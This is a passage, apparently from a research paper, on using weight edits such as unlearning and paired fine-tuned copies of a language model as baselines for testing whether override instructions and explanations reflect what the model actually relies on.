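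This makes it doubtful that an edited model is a reliable substitute for the original. If a fine-tuned copy no longer calls a tomato a fruit, the cause may be the missing definition or other changes from the training. Training a second copy in the same way on an unrelated fact would help distinguish these causes, much as a dummy instruction does in an override test. An override instruction also changes the situation, but it leaves the weights that produced the original answer and explanation unchanged. Tutek and colleagues' edits are much smaller than those from training on 40,000 documents, and in Llama-3-8B they rarely changed the answers to other questions. For an open model, unlearning is therefore a more credible way than such training to test an explanation by changing the weights.

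Changes to the weights could also provide a model that really lacks the information, as a baseline for testing override instructions. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on an invented definition and leave a second copy without it, then tell the first copy to ignore the definition and compare their answers. Any remaining difference would be leakage. Zhang and Stadie came close to this experiment with paired copies, only one of which had been trained on how events turned out, but they didn't tell either copy to ignore anything.
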